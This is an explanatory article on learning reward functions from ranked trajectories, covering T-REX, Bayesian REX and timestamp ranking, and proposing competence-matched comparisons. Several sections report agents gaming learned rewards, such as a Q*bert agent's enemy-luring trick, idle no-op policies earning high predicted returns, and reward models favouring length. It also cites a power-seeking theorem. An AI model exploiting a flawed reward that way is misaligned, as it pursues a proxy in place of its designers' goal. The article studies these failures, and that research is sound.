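# Competence-matched trajectory comparisons for learning rewards from rankings

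## Learning a goal from ranked trajectories

Ranking-based reward learning is a group of machine-learning methods that infer an agent's goal from examples of its behaviour, ordered from worse to better. The examples might be recordings of someone playing a video game or of a simulated robot learning to walk. The order can come from a person's judgment, a score, or the date of each recording. An algorithm then searches for a reward function that gives better examples higher totals than worse ones. A new agent can train on that reward function, and it sometimes performs much better than the best example.

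An agent that is improving at a game usually survives longer, sees more of the game and moves more precisely, while also collecting more of whatever the game is about. A goal inferred from trajectories ranked from worst to best may therefore reward the skill instead of the result the skill was meant to achieve. Competence-matched comparison is a proposed remedy that compares two stretches of behaviour that show the same skill and differ only in the result. Whether this can help depends on how a goal is inferred from a ranking.

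### States, policies and returns

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent's situation is called its state (in a video game, roughly what is on the screen). In each state, the agent picks an action, which takes it to a new state. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, usually a probability for each action in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states, and sometimes actions, in one run. A reward function assigns a number to each state, or to each state and action together. The return of a trajectory is the sum of those numbers over the run, often with a discount that makes later rewards count for less. If a game gives a reward of 1 for each coin and nothing else, a run that collects seven coins has an undiscounted return of 7. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return.

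Someone has to write the reward function that defines an agent's goal. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a standard simulated walker, whose hand-written reward combines survival, forward movement and a penalty on control effort. If the reward is badly written, an agent can score highly while doing something its designer didn't want.

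Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour. Most versions assume that the demonstrator is close to optimal and search for a reward under which the demonstrations are too. But a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, and a reward that makes a clumsy demonstrator look ideal will produce a clumsy agent. Rankings help with both problems. Zero reward gives every trajectory the same return, so a single pair with a clear winner rules it out, and a ranking doesn't require even the top trajectory to be good.

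### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from "this one is better" to a number, most of these methods use a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied it to clips of agent behaviour one or two seconds long. Write R(A) and R(B) for the predicted returns of two clips. The model's probability that a judge prefers B is

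P(B over A) = exp R(B) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(B) − R(A)))).

The second form shows that the probability depends only on the difference between the returns. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, 1 gives about 0.73, and 3 gives about 0.95. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

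Fitting the model means choosing the reward function that makes the observed preferences most probable. Each pair adds a penalty of −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the judge's actual preference. If R(B) exceeds R(A) by 1, the penalty is about 0.31 when the judge preferred B and about 1.31 when the judge preferred A. The optimiser adjusts the predicted rewards to reduce the total penalty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. The method is still in use, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents it as the canonical way to build a reward model for a language model.

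Because only the difference between returns counts, adding a constant to the reward of every state changes nothing when two clips have the same length, but it changes a great deal when the lengths differ. For example, a reward function that outputs 0.01 in every state gives a 200-step run a return of 2 and a 500-step run a return of 5, so the model gives the longer run a 95% chance of being preferred. If longer runs do tend to rank higher, this reward function will fit the data rather well, even though it treats every state the same. This is a calculation and not an experimental finding, but it shows how easily a learned reward can reflect how long a run survives instead of the goal.

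### T-REX, step by step

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation), an algorithm that uses the Bradley–Terry model. It starts from a list of trajectories ranked from worst to best. The ranking can come from any source, and the algorithm needs only what the agent observed, not its actions.

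The algorithm draws two trajectories at random from this list and cuts a short snippet of the same length from each. For most of the Atari games, a rule also restricted where the two snippets could start. The snippet from the higher-ranked trajectory gets the higher rank. That label can be wrong, since fifty frames from a bad game can show better play than fifty from a good one, and the method relies on having enough pairs for these errors to average out. Using snippets provides more training data, because twelve trajectories make only 66 pairs but thousands of different snippet pairs.

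A neural network then takes each state in a snippet and outputs one number, the predicted reward. Summing these rewards over the snippet gives its predicted return. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the two snippets' predicted returns into the probability P, and the optimiser adjusts the network to reduce the total of −log P, called the cross-entropy loss. After that, the rankings are no longer needed, and a new agent trains by ordinary reinforcement learning with the network's output in place of the true reward.

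The best-known test used eight Atari games. For each game, Brown and colleagues trained an agent with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and saved checkpoints, which are copies of its policy at successive moments of training. The demonstrations were twelve full games played by these checkpoints, ranked by their true scores. The reward network took stacks of four screen images as input, with the score and number of lives blanked out so that it could not rely on either. For seven of the games, it was trained on 6,000 pairs of snippets of 50 to 100 observations each. In Enduro, a racing game, short snippets produced no points, so the team used thinned-out versions of full trajectories instead.

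The agents trained on the learned rewards beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. In Breakout the best demonstration scored 32 and the new agent averaged 221.3; in Enduro the scores were 84 and 586.8. In Pong the new agent's average of −2.0 was better than the best demonstration's −6 but still a losing score, and the learned reward had come to favour longer games. The exception was Hero, a maze game with several objectives, where the best demonstration scored 13,235 and the new agent scored 0.

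An agent can score highly even when its learned reward function is poor. In Q\*bert, the agent scored 32,345.8, compared with 800 for the best demonstration, but the learned reward tracked the true score poorly on games outside the demonstrations. The agent had found that it could repeatedly lure an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that none of the demonstrations contained.

The method also tolerated considerable error in the rankings. Brown and colleagues paid online workers to compare the same Atari demonstrations, and the majority label matched the true order on between 58.6% of pairs (Enduro) and 88.1% (Breakout). The resulting agents still beat the best demonstration in five of eight games.

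Later papers have kept T-REX's reward learning and changed what comes after it. *TROFI* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2025) uses T-REX offline, where the agent can learn only from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. Some of the recordings are ranked, and the method learns a reward from the rankings, labels every recorded step with that reward and trains a policy on the labelled data. Summed over twelve simulated-robot datasets and one 3D game, it scored 1,051.9, against 1,026.4 for the same training with the true reward. The rankings came from true episode rewards, which stood in for human judgments. A decent policy is also weak evidence for a decent reward in this offline setting, since training with a constant reward on one dataset of expert recordings still scored 95.1, against 110.2 with the true reward. *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) extends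 T-REX to software agents in business settings.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, also proved a limit on ranking-based estimators of this type. There are datasets on which the truly optimal behaviour always scores at least a fixed amount below the optimum under the learned reward. On the same datasets, their own method, which uses a declared bound on how far each demonstrator falls short, shrinks this gap arbitrarily close to zero. They also point out that a ranking requires a strict preference, so it cannot use two demonstrators who are equally good at different things.

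### Ranking by timestamp

Someone still has to rank the trajectories for T-REX, and *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) lists this reliance on expert rankings among the method's drawbacks. Brown and colleagues tried to avoid it with timestamp ranking, which follows one learner as it improves and treats its later trajectories as better than its earlier ones. A learner's history consists of the trajectories it produces during training.

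They tested T-REX on three simulated robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo: HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant. Each robot's task is to move forward as fast as possible without falling. A PPO agent trained for 500 steps, and after every fifth step its current policy produced one trajectory. The experimenters formed overlapping "stages" from the worst of these trajectories, with higher stages including better demonstrations. Stage 1 for HalfCheetah and Hopper held the worst nine. They ran T-REX twice on each stage, once with the true ranking and once with the timestamps. The figures are average distances travelled over 25 trials.

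| Robot and stage | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, timestamp ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah 1 | 12.52 | 46.90 | 51.39 |
| HalfCheetah 2 | 44.98 | 61.56 | 54.90 |
| HalfCheetah 3 | 89.87 | 143.40 | 154.67 |
| Hopper 1 | 3.70 | 15.13 | 10.66 |
| Hopper 2 | 5.40 | 10.10 | 11.41 |
| Hopper 3 | 7.95 | 15.80 | 11.17 |
| Ant 1 | 1.56 | 4.93 | 5.55 |
| Ant 2 | 54.64 | 7.34 | 1.28 |

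Timestamps did better than the true ranking in four rows and worse in the other four. Some of these differences are weak evidence. For example, the HalfCheetah result of 154.67 has a standard deviation of 57.43. The timestamp agent outperformed the best demonstration in seven rows. It failed on Ant at stage 2, where it covered 1.28 compared with the demonstration's 54.64. The true ranking reached only 7.34 there, so timestamps alone don't explain the failure.

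Brown and colleagues concluded that T-REX can infer a meaningful reward from a learner's progress alone. The table supports this for these robots, with two reservations. True returns determined which trajectories went into each stage, so the sorting did not rely on timestamps alone. The training reward also included a hand-written penalty on joint torques, though the penalty alone produced no forward movement.

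The choice of tasks is a larger concern. For a robot whose goal is to run without falling, staying upright and moving well are nearly the whole goal, so a reward function that credited only skilled locomotion would have done fine on this test. The results therefore don't show whether the learned reward captured the goal or only the skill. Showing that would require a task in which a robot can act skillfully without achieving the goal.

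*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) adopts the "learning from a learner" setting, in which the observer sees the learner's successive policies and looks for the reward that explains each update. Timestamp ranking uses much less of the learner's history, keeping only the order.

### Competence and the matched pair

Many reward functions can fit the same ranking of trajectories. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) study a related method, which learns from ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". Assuming noise-free ratings, they prove that the solutions to their objective are exactly the reward functions that put the rated trajectories in the right order. They present this as a strength, and it is, because no objective can narrow the set further without extra assumptions. But it also means that if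 the number of steps survived happens to put the trajectories in the same order as the number of coins collected, a reward for surviving is as good a solution as a reward for coins.

Competence here means skill that serves many goals. Its three parts are survival (staying in play), coverage (reaching many different states), and control (executing movements precisely). A goal-relevant outcome is a result that is valuable in itself under the agent's goal, such as coins collected.

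Survival serves many goals because an agent that is out of the game can do nothing more in it. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes this idea by proving that in environments with certain symmetries, which are common where an agent can be shut down or destroyed, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options open. The theorem applies to optimal policies, not half-trained ones, and it has exceptions. For example, a reward function that gives reward only at the terminal state makes ending the game the best move.

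How much of a game an agent explores affects its score, because it can only collect rewards it reaches. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents without the game score, rewarding them only for reaching situations they had predicted wrongly. One version still collected more game points than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, the agents also learned to stay alive, because losing the last life brings back the original wall of bricks, which is easy to predict. Burda and colleagues note that a reward of +1 for each step alive is enough for a high score in that game. In a few games, however, the curious agents did worse than random ones.

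The argument for control is that nearly any plan requires the agent to move as it intends. A related idea is "empowerment", a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence its future states. In *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025) trained agents in a small grid world to seek out states with high empowerment before giving them a task, and report that the agents then learned new tasks faster. This supports the idea that control is useful for many goals. However, empowerment is a property of the state, so it is the same for a clumsy agent and a skilled one in the same position, and doesn't measure how much control either has.

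A competence-matched pair is two trajectories or snippets with equal measured competence but different goal-relevant outcomes. Suppose someone who has never heard of parcel delivery is trying to learn what a bicycle courier's job is from two one-hour recordings. In both, the rider stays upright, covers the same number of streets and takes the corners equally cleanly. The rider delivers nine parcels in one and three in the other, and the dispatcher prefers the hour with nine. Riding skill cannot explain that preference because it is the same in both recordings. If the recordings had come from the courier's first week and third month, the later hour would have had both more parcels and better riding, and the observer could reasonably have concluded that the job was to ride well.

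The same concern comes up with language models. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, the choice of the rejected answer, which may come from an earlier checkpoint, determines which distinctions a reward model can learn. If every rejected answer is obviously bad, the model may learn a coarse preference about format and miss subtle differences in truthfulness. Pairs taken from a learner's chronological history are much like this, because the less skilled attempt is the loser in nearly every pair.

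"Competence-matched" describes a way of designing comparisons, not an established algorithm. There seems to be no published experiment that matches a learner's history on competence as a whole. The case for matching so far rests on argument and arithmetic, whereas T-REX and timestamp ranking have experimental support.

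## Checking whether skill alone explains the ranking

Building matched pairs takes work and discards data, so it helps to check first whether they are needed. An experimenter can correlate each measure of skill with rank and fit a ranker using only those measures. Both checks require only the ranked trajectories. A third check is to learn a reward function from the original, unmatched ranking and use it to score a policy that survives or plays well while ignoring the goal.

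### Correlating skill with rank

Each trajectory gets separate scores for survival (steps before the run ended), coverage (distinct states visited) and control (for example, the share of jumps that land). A rank correlation such as Kendall's tau then compares each set of scores with the ranking. Tau is the number of trajectory pairs that the scores and the ranking put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If there are no ties, preferring the trajectory with the higher score matches the ranking on a fraction (1 + tau)/2 of the pairs, so a tau of 0.6 means 80% agreement.

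The correlation between run length and score can be very high. For *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) trained an agent on the true score of Beam Rider, an Atari shooting game, and saved four checkpoints, A to D. The average run grew from 1,372.6 steps for A to 2,965.0 for D, while the average score grew from 480.6 to 2,586.7. The four checkpoints are in the same order by average length as by average score (tau is 1), and the ordinary correlation between the two averages is 0.997.

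That doesn't prove that a reward function learned from such runs would reward survival. An agent that stays alive longer has time to shoot down more enemies, so a reward function that counted only destroyed enemies would show the same correlation. Length explains only part of the higher scores in Beam Rider, since score per step also rises, from 0.35 for A to 0.87 for D. The later checkpoints last about 2.2 times longer and score about 2.5 times faster.

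The T-REX reward for Pong does seem to have picked up game length. Brown and colleagues found that it had overfitted to the weak demonstrations and preferred long games without a significant win or loss. The rules of Pong suggest why. A game ends when one side has 21 points, and the reported score is the difference between the two sides. All the demonstrations were defeats, with an average score of −15.6. Closer defeats are longer games, since a 21–0 defeat takes 21 points to play and a 21–15 defeat takes 36. But a better win is a shorter game, and a 21–0 win is as short as a 21–0 defeat. A reward for longer games would therefore fit the demonstrations well and be highest for a nearly even game.

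This explanation is an inference from the rules, and it is incomplete because the snippets were of equal length, so the network couldn't simply count steps. Presumably the network responded to something on the screen that is more common in long games.

### Fitting a ranker that sees only skill

Separate correlations can miss combinations, since two skills that each predict the ranking moderately well may together reproduce it. A skill-only ranker tests them jointly. It is the Bradley–Terry model with skill measures in place of the reward network:

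P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · (k(B) − k(A)))).

Here k(A) is the list of A's skill measures, and w is a list of fitted weights, one per measure. The number to report is the ranker's accuracy on trajectories left out of the fit. Whole trajectories should be held out, not just pairs, because snippets from the same trajectory resemble each other, and having them in both sets would inflate the accuracy. The ranker's inputs should also come from the same units that the reward network trains on. If those units are snippets of equal length, the length of the full game is not a fair input.

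The ranker's accuracy is most useful when compared with the full reward network's accuracy on the same held-out pairs. If the ranker gets 95 out of 100 pairs right and the network gets 96, skill can explain almost everything in the ranking, and the five pairs the ranker gets wrong are the most informative in the data.

No one seems to have published such a ranker for a learner's history. The closest tested equivalent is in language models, where answer length plays roughly the same role as survival in a game. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how often the rule "prefer the longer answer" matched the recorded preference in three datasets. The rule matched on 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of pairs, not far above the 50% expected by chance. But the rewards learned from the same datasets had correlations with length of 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67, and the highest correlation came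 from the dataset where the rule was least accurate.

The learned reward may therefore rely on skill even if the skill-only ranker has low accuracy. Singhal and colleagues traced the problem to uneven learning. On most training pairs the reward model never became confident either way, and the pairs on which it did become confident largely followed the length rule, including many that it got wrong. They also trained language models on a reward that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. Simulated judges preferred these models' answers to the starting model's 56%, 59% and 64% of the time, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% for models trained on the learned reward. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may also have favored longer answers.

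*JudgmentBench* (2026), a comparison of methods for assessing written work, is at the other extreme, because the longer output was also the better one in 99.3% of comparisons. Human judges picked the better one only 66.9% of the time. The researchers generated new outputs to set lengths and asked the same people to judge again, but their analysis still couldn't separate a bias towards length from a response to quality. When a skill-only ranker is nearly perfect, skill and quality would give different rankings in almost none of the original comparisons, so collecting more of the same kind won't help separate the two.

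### Scoring a policy that ignores the goal

The correlation and the ranker describe only the data. To test the learned reward itself, the experimenter can check whether it gives a high score to a policy that is long-lived or skilled but does nothing towards the goal.

Brown and colleagues did this with Bayesian REX, a relative of T-REX that keeps many reward functions instead of one. A pre-trained network turns each game screen into 64 features, and a reward function is a set of weights on those features. The algorithm draws 200,000 sets of weights, favouring those that make the ranking of twelve demonstrations probable under the Bradley–Terry model. A policy's predicted return is its average return over these samples. Its 5th-percentile bound, which only 5% of the samples fall below, is a cautious estimate of how good the policy is.

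They suspected that a small positive reward at every step could make any long run look good. To test this, they used a no-op policy, which always chooses the action that does nothing. In Beam Rider, it survived without scoring until the emulator timed out after 99,994 steps. The per-step columns below come from dividing their averages.

| Policy | Length | Score | Score per step | Predicted return | Predicted reward per step | 5th-percentile bound |
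|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,372.6 | 480.6 | 0.35 | 17.1 | 0.0125 | 7.9 |
| B | 1,412.8 | 703.4 | 0.50 | 22.7 | 0.0161 | 11.9 |
| C | 2,389.9 | 1,828.5 | 0.77 | 45.5 | 0.0190 | 24.9 |
| D | 2,965.0 | 2,586.7 | 0.87 | 57.6 | 0.0194 | 31.5 |
| No-op | 99,994.0 | 0 | 0 | 102.5 | 0.0010 | −1,557.1 |

The no-op policy has the highest predicted return in the table. Its predicted reward per step is about 12 times smaller than A's, so the learned reward distinguishes idling from playing. But its run lasts about 73 times longer, so its predicted return is about 6 times larger (73/12). Compared with D, its predicted reward per step is 19 times smaller, but its run is 34 times longer, so its predicted return is 1.8 times larger.

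The bound, however, is a return of −1,557.1 over 99,994 steps, or about −0.016 per step, compared with an average of +0.001. The sampled reward functions thus assign only slightly different values to one idle step, but the values differ in sign, and the difference adds up over the length of the run. None of the checkpoints has a negative bound. In this game, a negative bound indicates that the ranking has not determined the value of idling.

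It worked less well in Breakout, where the no-op policy never releases the ball. Over 7,000 steps that policy scored nothing but had a predicted return of 41.2, against 13.9 for Breakout's checkpoint D. The no-op policy's bound was 1.0, higher than A's 0.5. A policy trained on the single most probable reward function played by far the best, averaging 401 points, but had the lowest bound, −370.2. Brown and colleagues suggest its bound was so low because the demonstrations were too weak to show that the upper rows of bricks were worth hitting.

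They then added two runs to the ranking, one from the 401-point policy at the top and one from the no-op policy at the bottom. The strong policy's bound rose to 289.1 and the no-op policy's predicted return fell to −5.0, apparently because one long, bad run was enough to break the link between length and rank.

The bound may also depend on when the experimenter stops the run. In an earlier version of the work, *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, Brown and Niekum (2019) let the Breakout no-op policy continue to 99,994 steps. Its predicted return was 6,256.2 and its bound was −134.9, well below A's, though the features also differed. They also trained a Beam Rider policy on the average learned reward. It lasted 2.8 times as long as D and scored a third as much, but its predicted return (97.4 against 20.7) and its bound (61.2 against 9.6) were both higher than D's, so the bound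 did not reveal the policy's poor performance.

Seaquest, a submarine game, is the clearest failure. The no-op policy had a predicted return of 2,471.6 and a bound of 842.5, compared with 55.8 and 25.3 for D. The predicted reward per step was between 0.022 and 0.025 for all four checkpoints and the no-op policy, so the learned reward was close to constant for each step survived. The true score per step also barely changed from B to D, so length and score carried nearly the same information. Adding a single 3,000-step stretch of idling at the bottom of the ranking lowered the no-op policy's predicted return to −321.7.

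In Enduro and Space Invaders, doing nothing doesn't prolong the game. The no-op policy lasted about as long as A in Enduro and slightly less long in Space Invaders, and it had the lowest predicted return in both. This is expected if length caused the errors elsewhere.

### Reading the no-op result

Part of the effect may come from a design choice in Bayesian REX, where Brown and colleagues rejected any reward function that gave the worst demonstration a negative return. This ruled out rewards that are negative at nearly every step, which would have given a very long idle run a very low return.

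They also trained five ordinary T-REX networks on the same demonstrations, and the networks' average prediction ranked the no-op policy last in all five games. This is real counter-evidence, but in Seaquest the same networks also ranked B, C and D below A, although those checkpoints scored more than two and a half times as much and lasted twice as long. This looks like a reward that includes a negative constant at every step. T-REX compares snippets of equal length, so its training doesn't determine this constant, and long runs can end up with high or low totals. A reward with a negative constant would pass the no-op check by penalizing long runs rather than poor play.

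This kind of bias can also come from the learning code. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for reward learning and imitation, includes two environments that test for it. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or step into a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in one environment and −1 in the other. An algorithm biased towards long episodes does well in the first and badly in the second, and one biased towards short episodes does the reverse.

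Christiano and colleagues went further and removed variable-length episodes from their experiments, because the way an episode ends reveals information about the task. When a simulated robot fell over, it received a penalty and the episode continued. The Atari agents got no signal when they lost a life.

A no-op policy tests only survival. Skilled play that doesn't pursue the goal is a harder test, and one of the Bayesian REX researchers included some when playing eight games of Space Invaders, each in a different way. In one game the player hid behind a barrier and never fired. In another the player dodged lasers and fired, but tried to miss. Both games scored 0, yet their predicted returns (83.0 and 66.0) were higher than that of a game that scored 315 points (56.2). Across the eight games, predicted return ranks 27 of the 28 pairs in the same order as length does, but only 14 of the 22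 pairs whose scores differ in the same order as score does.

The researchers then looked at only the first 600 steps of the seven games that lasted that long. Agreement with the full-game scores rose from 10 of 18 pairs to 17 of 18. In Beam Rider, four human games of 1,000 steps each also came out in the right order, including one in which the player moved and fired busily while trying not to hit anything. So the learned rewards contained information about the goal, but differences in game length had obscured it.

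Aimless play can come from trained agents instead of people. Burda and colleagues trained both players in Pong on curiosity alone, and the rallies grew so long that they broke the emulator. Agents like these would be a good test of a reward suspected of increasing with game length.

However, equal length was not always enough. Brown and colleagues compared 2,000-step stretches of Beam Rider from an agent trained on the true score and one trained on a Bayesian REX reward. The first stretch scored 2,135.2 and had a predicted return of 36.7, while the second scored 649.4 and had a predicted return of 68.1. Survival can't explain the second's higher predicted return, because both stretches lasted equally long. The learned reward function must have rewarded something else, possibly another skill.

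## Deciding which skills to match, and what a matched pair can show

If two trajectories are matched only on survival, differences in coverage or control could still explain why one is preferred. Matching every skill isn't safe either, because a skill can be part of the goal or a result of pursuing it. Which skills to match depends on what a matched pair contributes to the fitted reward.

### What a matched pair identifies

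Let g be a trajectory's goal outcome, such as coins collected, and s a measure of skill, such as steps survived. Suppose the return is

R = w_g·g + w_s·s,

where the algorithm has to find the weights w_g and w_s. If coins are the whole goal, the right answer is a positive w_g and a w_s of zero. For two trajectories A and B, write Δg and Δs for B's value minus A's. The Bradley–Terry probability P that a judge prefers B then depends on one number, the logit:

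w_g·Δg + w_s·Δs.

In a competence-matched pair, Δs is 0, so the logit is w_g·Δg. A preference for the run with more coins then raises w_g, and no value of w_s can explain that preference.

For the same reason, the pair contains no information about w_s. The predicted probability is the same whether w_s is 0 or 1,000. Similarly, *Methodological issues of confounding in analytical epidemiologic studies* notes that a study cannot assess a factor as a cause of disease after matching on it. Fitting a reward to matched pairs alone leaves w_s wherever training started it, or moves it to zero if the training penalises large weights. Nothing in the data supports that zero. Pairs of equal-length snippets likewise contain no information about any constant reward per step.

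Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a general version. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and bound the error in the weights after n comparisons. The bound shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, but it measures error only along directions in which the compared trajectories differ. If every pair has Δs = 0, the measured error excludes any error in w_s, however large, and adding more such pairs doesn't help. Zhu and colleagues also construct cases in which a policy that maximises the fitted reward stays well below the optimum, however many comparisons are used. In the same setting, a method that discounts actions with little data behind them comes close to the optimum.

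### Five trajectories

A small invented example shows both halves of the argument. Coins are the whole goal.

| Trajectory | Steps survived | Coins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 2 | 200 | 2 |
| 3 | 300 | 3 |
| 4 | 300 | 5 |
| 5 | 400 | 5 |

Five trajectories make ten pairs. Nine have a strict winner on coins, and the tenth, trajectories 4 and 5, is a tie. The rule "prefer the longer run" picks the winner in eight of the nine. It fails only on trajectories 3 and 4, which both lasted 300 steps. They are the only competence-matched pair, and the only pair that shows coins matter.

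A reward of 1 per step and 0.001 per coin also puts all nine strict pairs in the right order, so these pairs don't show that survival is worthless. An agent trained on that reward would give up 999 coins to survive one more step. More matched pairs wouldn't rule the reward out, since each requires only that w_g be positive.

Comparing trajectories 4 and 5 can rule it out. They are a goal-matched pair with equal coins and a survival difference of 100 steps, so their logit is 100·w_s. If a judge calls them equally good, the correct probability is 0.5, which requires w_s = 0.

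A timestamp ranking gets this pair wrong. If the learner produced the five trajectories in the order shown, the timestamps put trajectory 5 above trajectory 4, which turns a tie into evidence for survival. All ten pairs are now strict. Survival matches the timestamp order on nine of them and ties on one, and so do coins, so the timestamps alone can't show which of the two was the goal.

Even when the labels are right, the weights are hard to estimate if skill and goal outcomes rise together. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that no method can separate the effects of two perfectly correlated factors, and they measured the effect of weaker correlations. They scored language-model answers for truthfulness and for following instructions, and generated preferences from a reward that weighted these ¼ and ¾. Then they trained reward models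 on datasets with different correlations between the two scores. Raising the training correlation from 0 to 0.9 lowered accuracy from 64.5% to 57.8% on test answers where the scores were negatively correlated, but only from 69.3% to 67.6% on test answers that resembled the training data. An ordinary held-out test would therefore barely have revealed the problem.

### Ties that remove the reward for skill

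The Bradley–Terry fit needs a penalty for tied pairs. A natural choice is to split the label evenly, which gives a penalty of −½·log P − ½·log(1 − P). The penalty is lowest, about 0.69, when the two predicted returns are equal, and rises to about 1.55 when they differ by 3.

How many ties the fit needs depends on how large the weights can grow. If w_g has no limit, one tie is enough in principle, because coins alone can then account for every strict pair and any reward for survival only increases the penalty on the tie. In practice, training stops early or penalises large weights. Suppose w_g stays at 1 per coin in the five-trajectory example. The best-fitting value of 100 steps of survival is unlimited without the tie, 1.25 coins with the tie counted once, 0.31 coins if it counts ten times, and 0.04 coins if it counts a hundred times. The survival weight persists because the strict labels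 are always correct, while a model with w_g = 1 assigns the wrong answer a 27% probability when runs differ by one coin. Rewarding survival brings the model's predictions closer to the labels. A handful of ties among thousands of strict pairs may therefore do little to reduce the survival weight unless they count for more in the loss.

Work on reward models for language offers experimental support. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents Crome, a method that adds two kinds of artificial pair to the training data. The first kind is close to a competence-matched pair: a language model rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one respect that matters, such as factual accuracy, and the better version is labeled as preferred. The second kind pairs answers that differ mainly in things that shouldn't matter and labels them as tied.

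Srivastava and colleagues tested several ways of making the ties, and all of them did better than a version without ties. The version that did best on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, paired two answers with an unrelated question, so that neither answer was relevant. The version that did best on a test with reworded inputs rewrote the losing answer to match the winner's content while keeping the loser's style. They acknowledge that the content of rewritten ties never matches perfectly. Ties between trajectories have a similar weakness, since two runs with five coins each may differ in something else that matters to the goal.

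An experimenter can find competence-matched pairs by measuring only skill, then use the labels to learn which run is better. Finding goal-matched pairs requires either a measure of the goal, which the method is trying to learn, or a judge who can say that two runs are equally good.

### Measuring survival, coverage and control

Survival is the easiest to measure, although a time limit hides differences between the runs that reach it.

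In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) measured coverage using only stored recordings. They shrank each game screen to 8 × 8 pixels with four brightness levels, so that similar screens fell into the same bucket, and counted how often an agent visited each bucket. If p_i is the share of time spent in bucket i, coverage is the entropy −Σ p_i·ln p_i, which is high when an agent visits many buckets evenly. Over 100 million frames of Breakout, an agent that did nothing scored 0, a random agent 7.9 and an agent driven by curiosity 16.2.

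The entropy of a single run of n steps can't exceed ln n, which is 4.6 for 100 steps and 5.7 for 300, so longer runs have an advantage. Comparing coverage over the same number of steps removes this advantage. Entropy can also be high without any skill. In Minecraft, the random agent scored highest because moving the camera produces many different images.

Control is the hardest of the three. A common candidate is empowerment, which earlier came up as a property of a state. Matusch and colleagues computed a version that depends on the agent's behaviour. It asks how much the next screen reveals about which action the agent took, given the current screen:

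E = H(a | x) − H(a | x, x′).

Here H is entropy, a is the action, x is the current screen and x′ is the next screen. The measure can be a very poor indicator of skill. In Breakout, the random agent had the highest value, 0.40, against 0.35 for an agent trained on the score, because nearly any action moves the paddle. The formula also gives zero to an expert who always takes the same action in the same situation, since the action then has no entropy. A count of errors, such as missed jumps or collisions, is cruder but closer to what control means here.

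Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, extend the idea to states further in the future and estimate it for agents that act through text. They propose it as a measure of general capability that doesn't depend on a particular goal, and find that it correlates strongly with average task performance. But the measure also depends on the agent's surroundings. An agent shut in by immovable boxes scored very low because it could only move between two squares, so a comparison of skill should use runs from the same level.

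A single score is unlikely to measure both coverage and control. Matusch and colleagues found a correlation of 0.66 between their measures of coverage and control across 26 combinations of agent and game. In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025), which compared people with trained agents, children matched or exceeded the agents on entropy, but two of the agents exceeded the children on empowerment.

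The alternative to scoring the trajectory is to test the checkpoint on tasks that don't involve the goal. An experimenter could remove the coins from a level, let each checkpoint play it thirty times, and record how long it lasts, how many places it reaches in 200 steps and how many jumps it lands. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, did something similar with language models. One of their tasks was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of each block's height. In a separate task, they recorded how accurately each model could estimate a block's height when that was all it had to do. Simulations then gave the score that a model with this accuracy should reach on the tower, and their measure of goal-directedness is

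(actual score − random score) / (score at full use of its skills − random score).

Most models scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only one step in building the tower. A trajectory therefore shows only the skill the agent used in that run, and a separate test can reveal more.

A separate test keeps the goal from influencing the measure of skill, and repeating it averages out luck. However, it requires the saved policy, and many histories contain only recordings. A policy trained to collect coins may also stand still in a level without any, and so look less skilled than it is. The test also gives every run from one checkpoint the same score, although some runs last much longer than others. The reward network scores runs, so Δs in the logit is the difference between two runs, not two checkpoints. Matching therefore normally uses the measure from the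 trajectory, with the separate test as a check that the goal hasn't distorted that measure.

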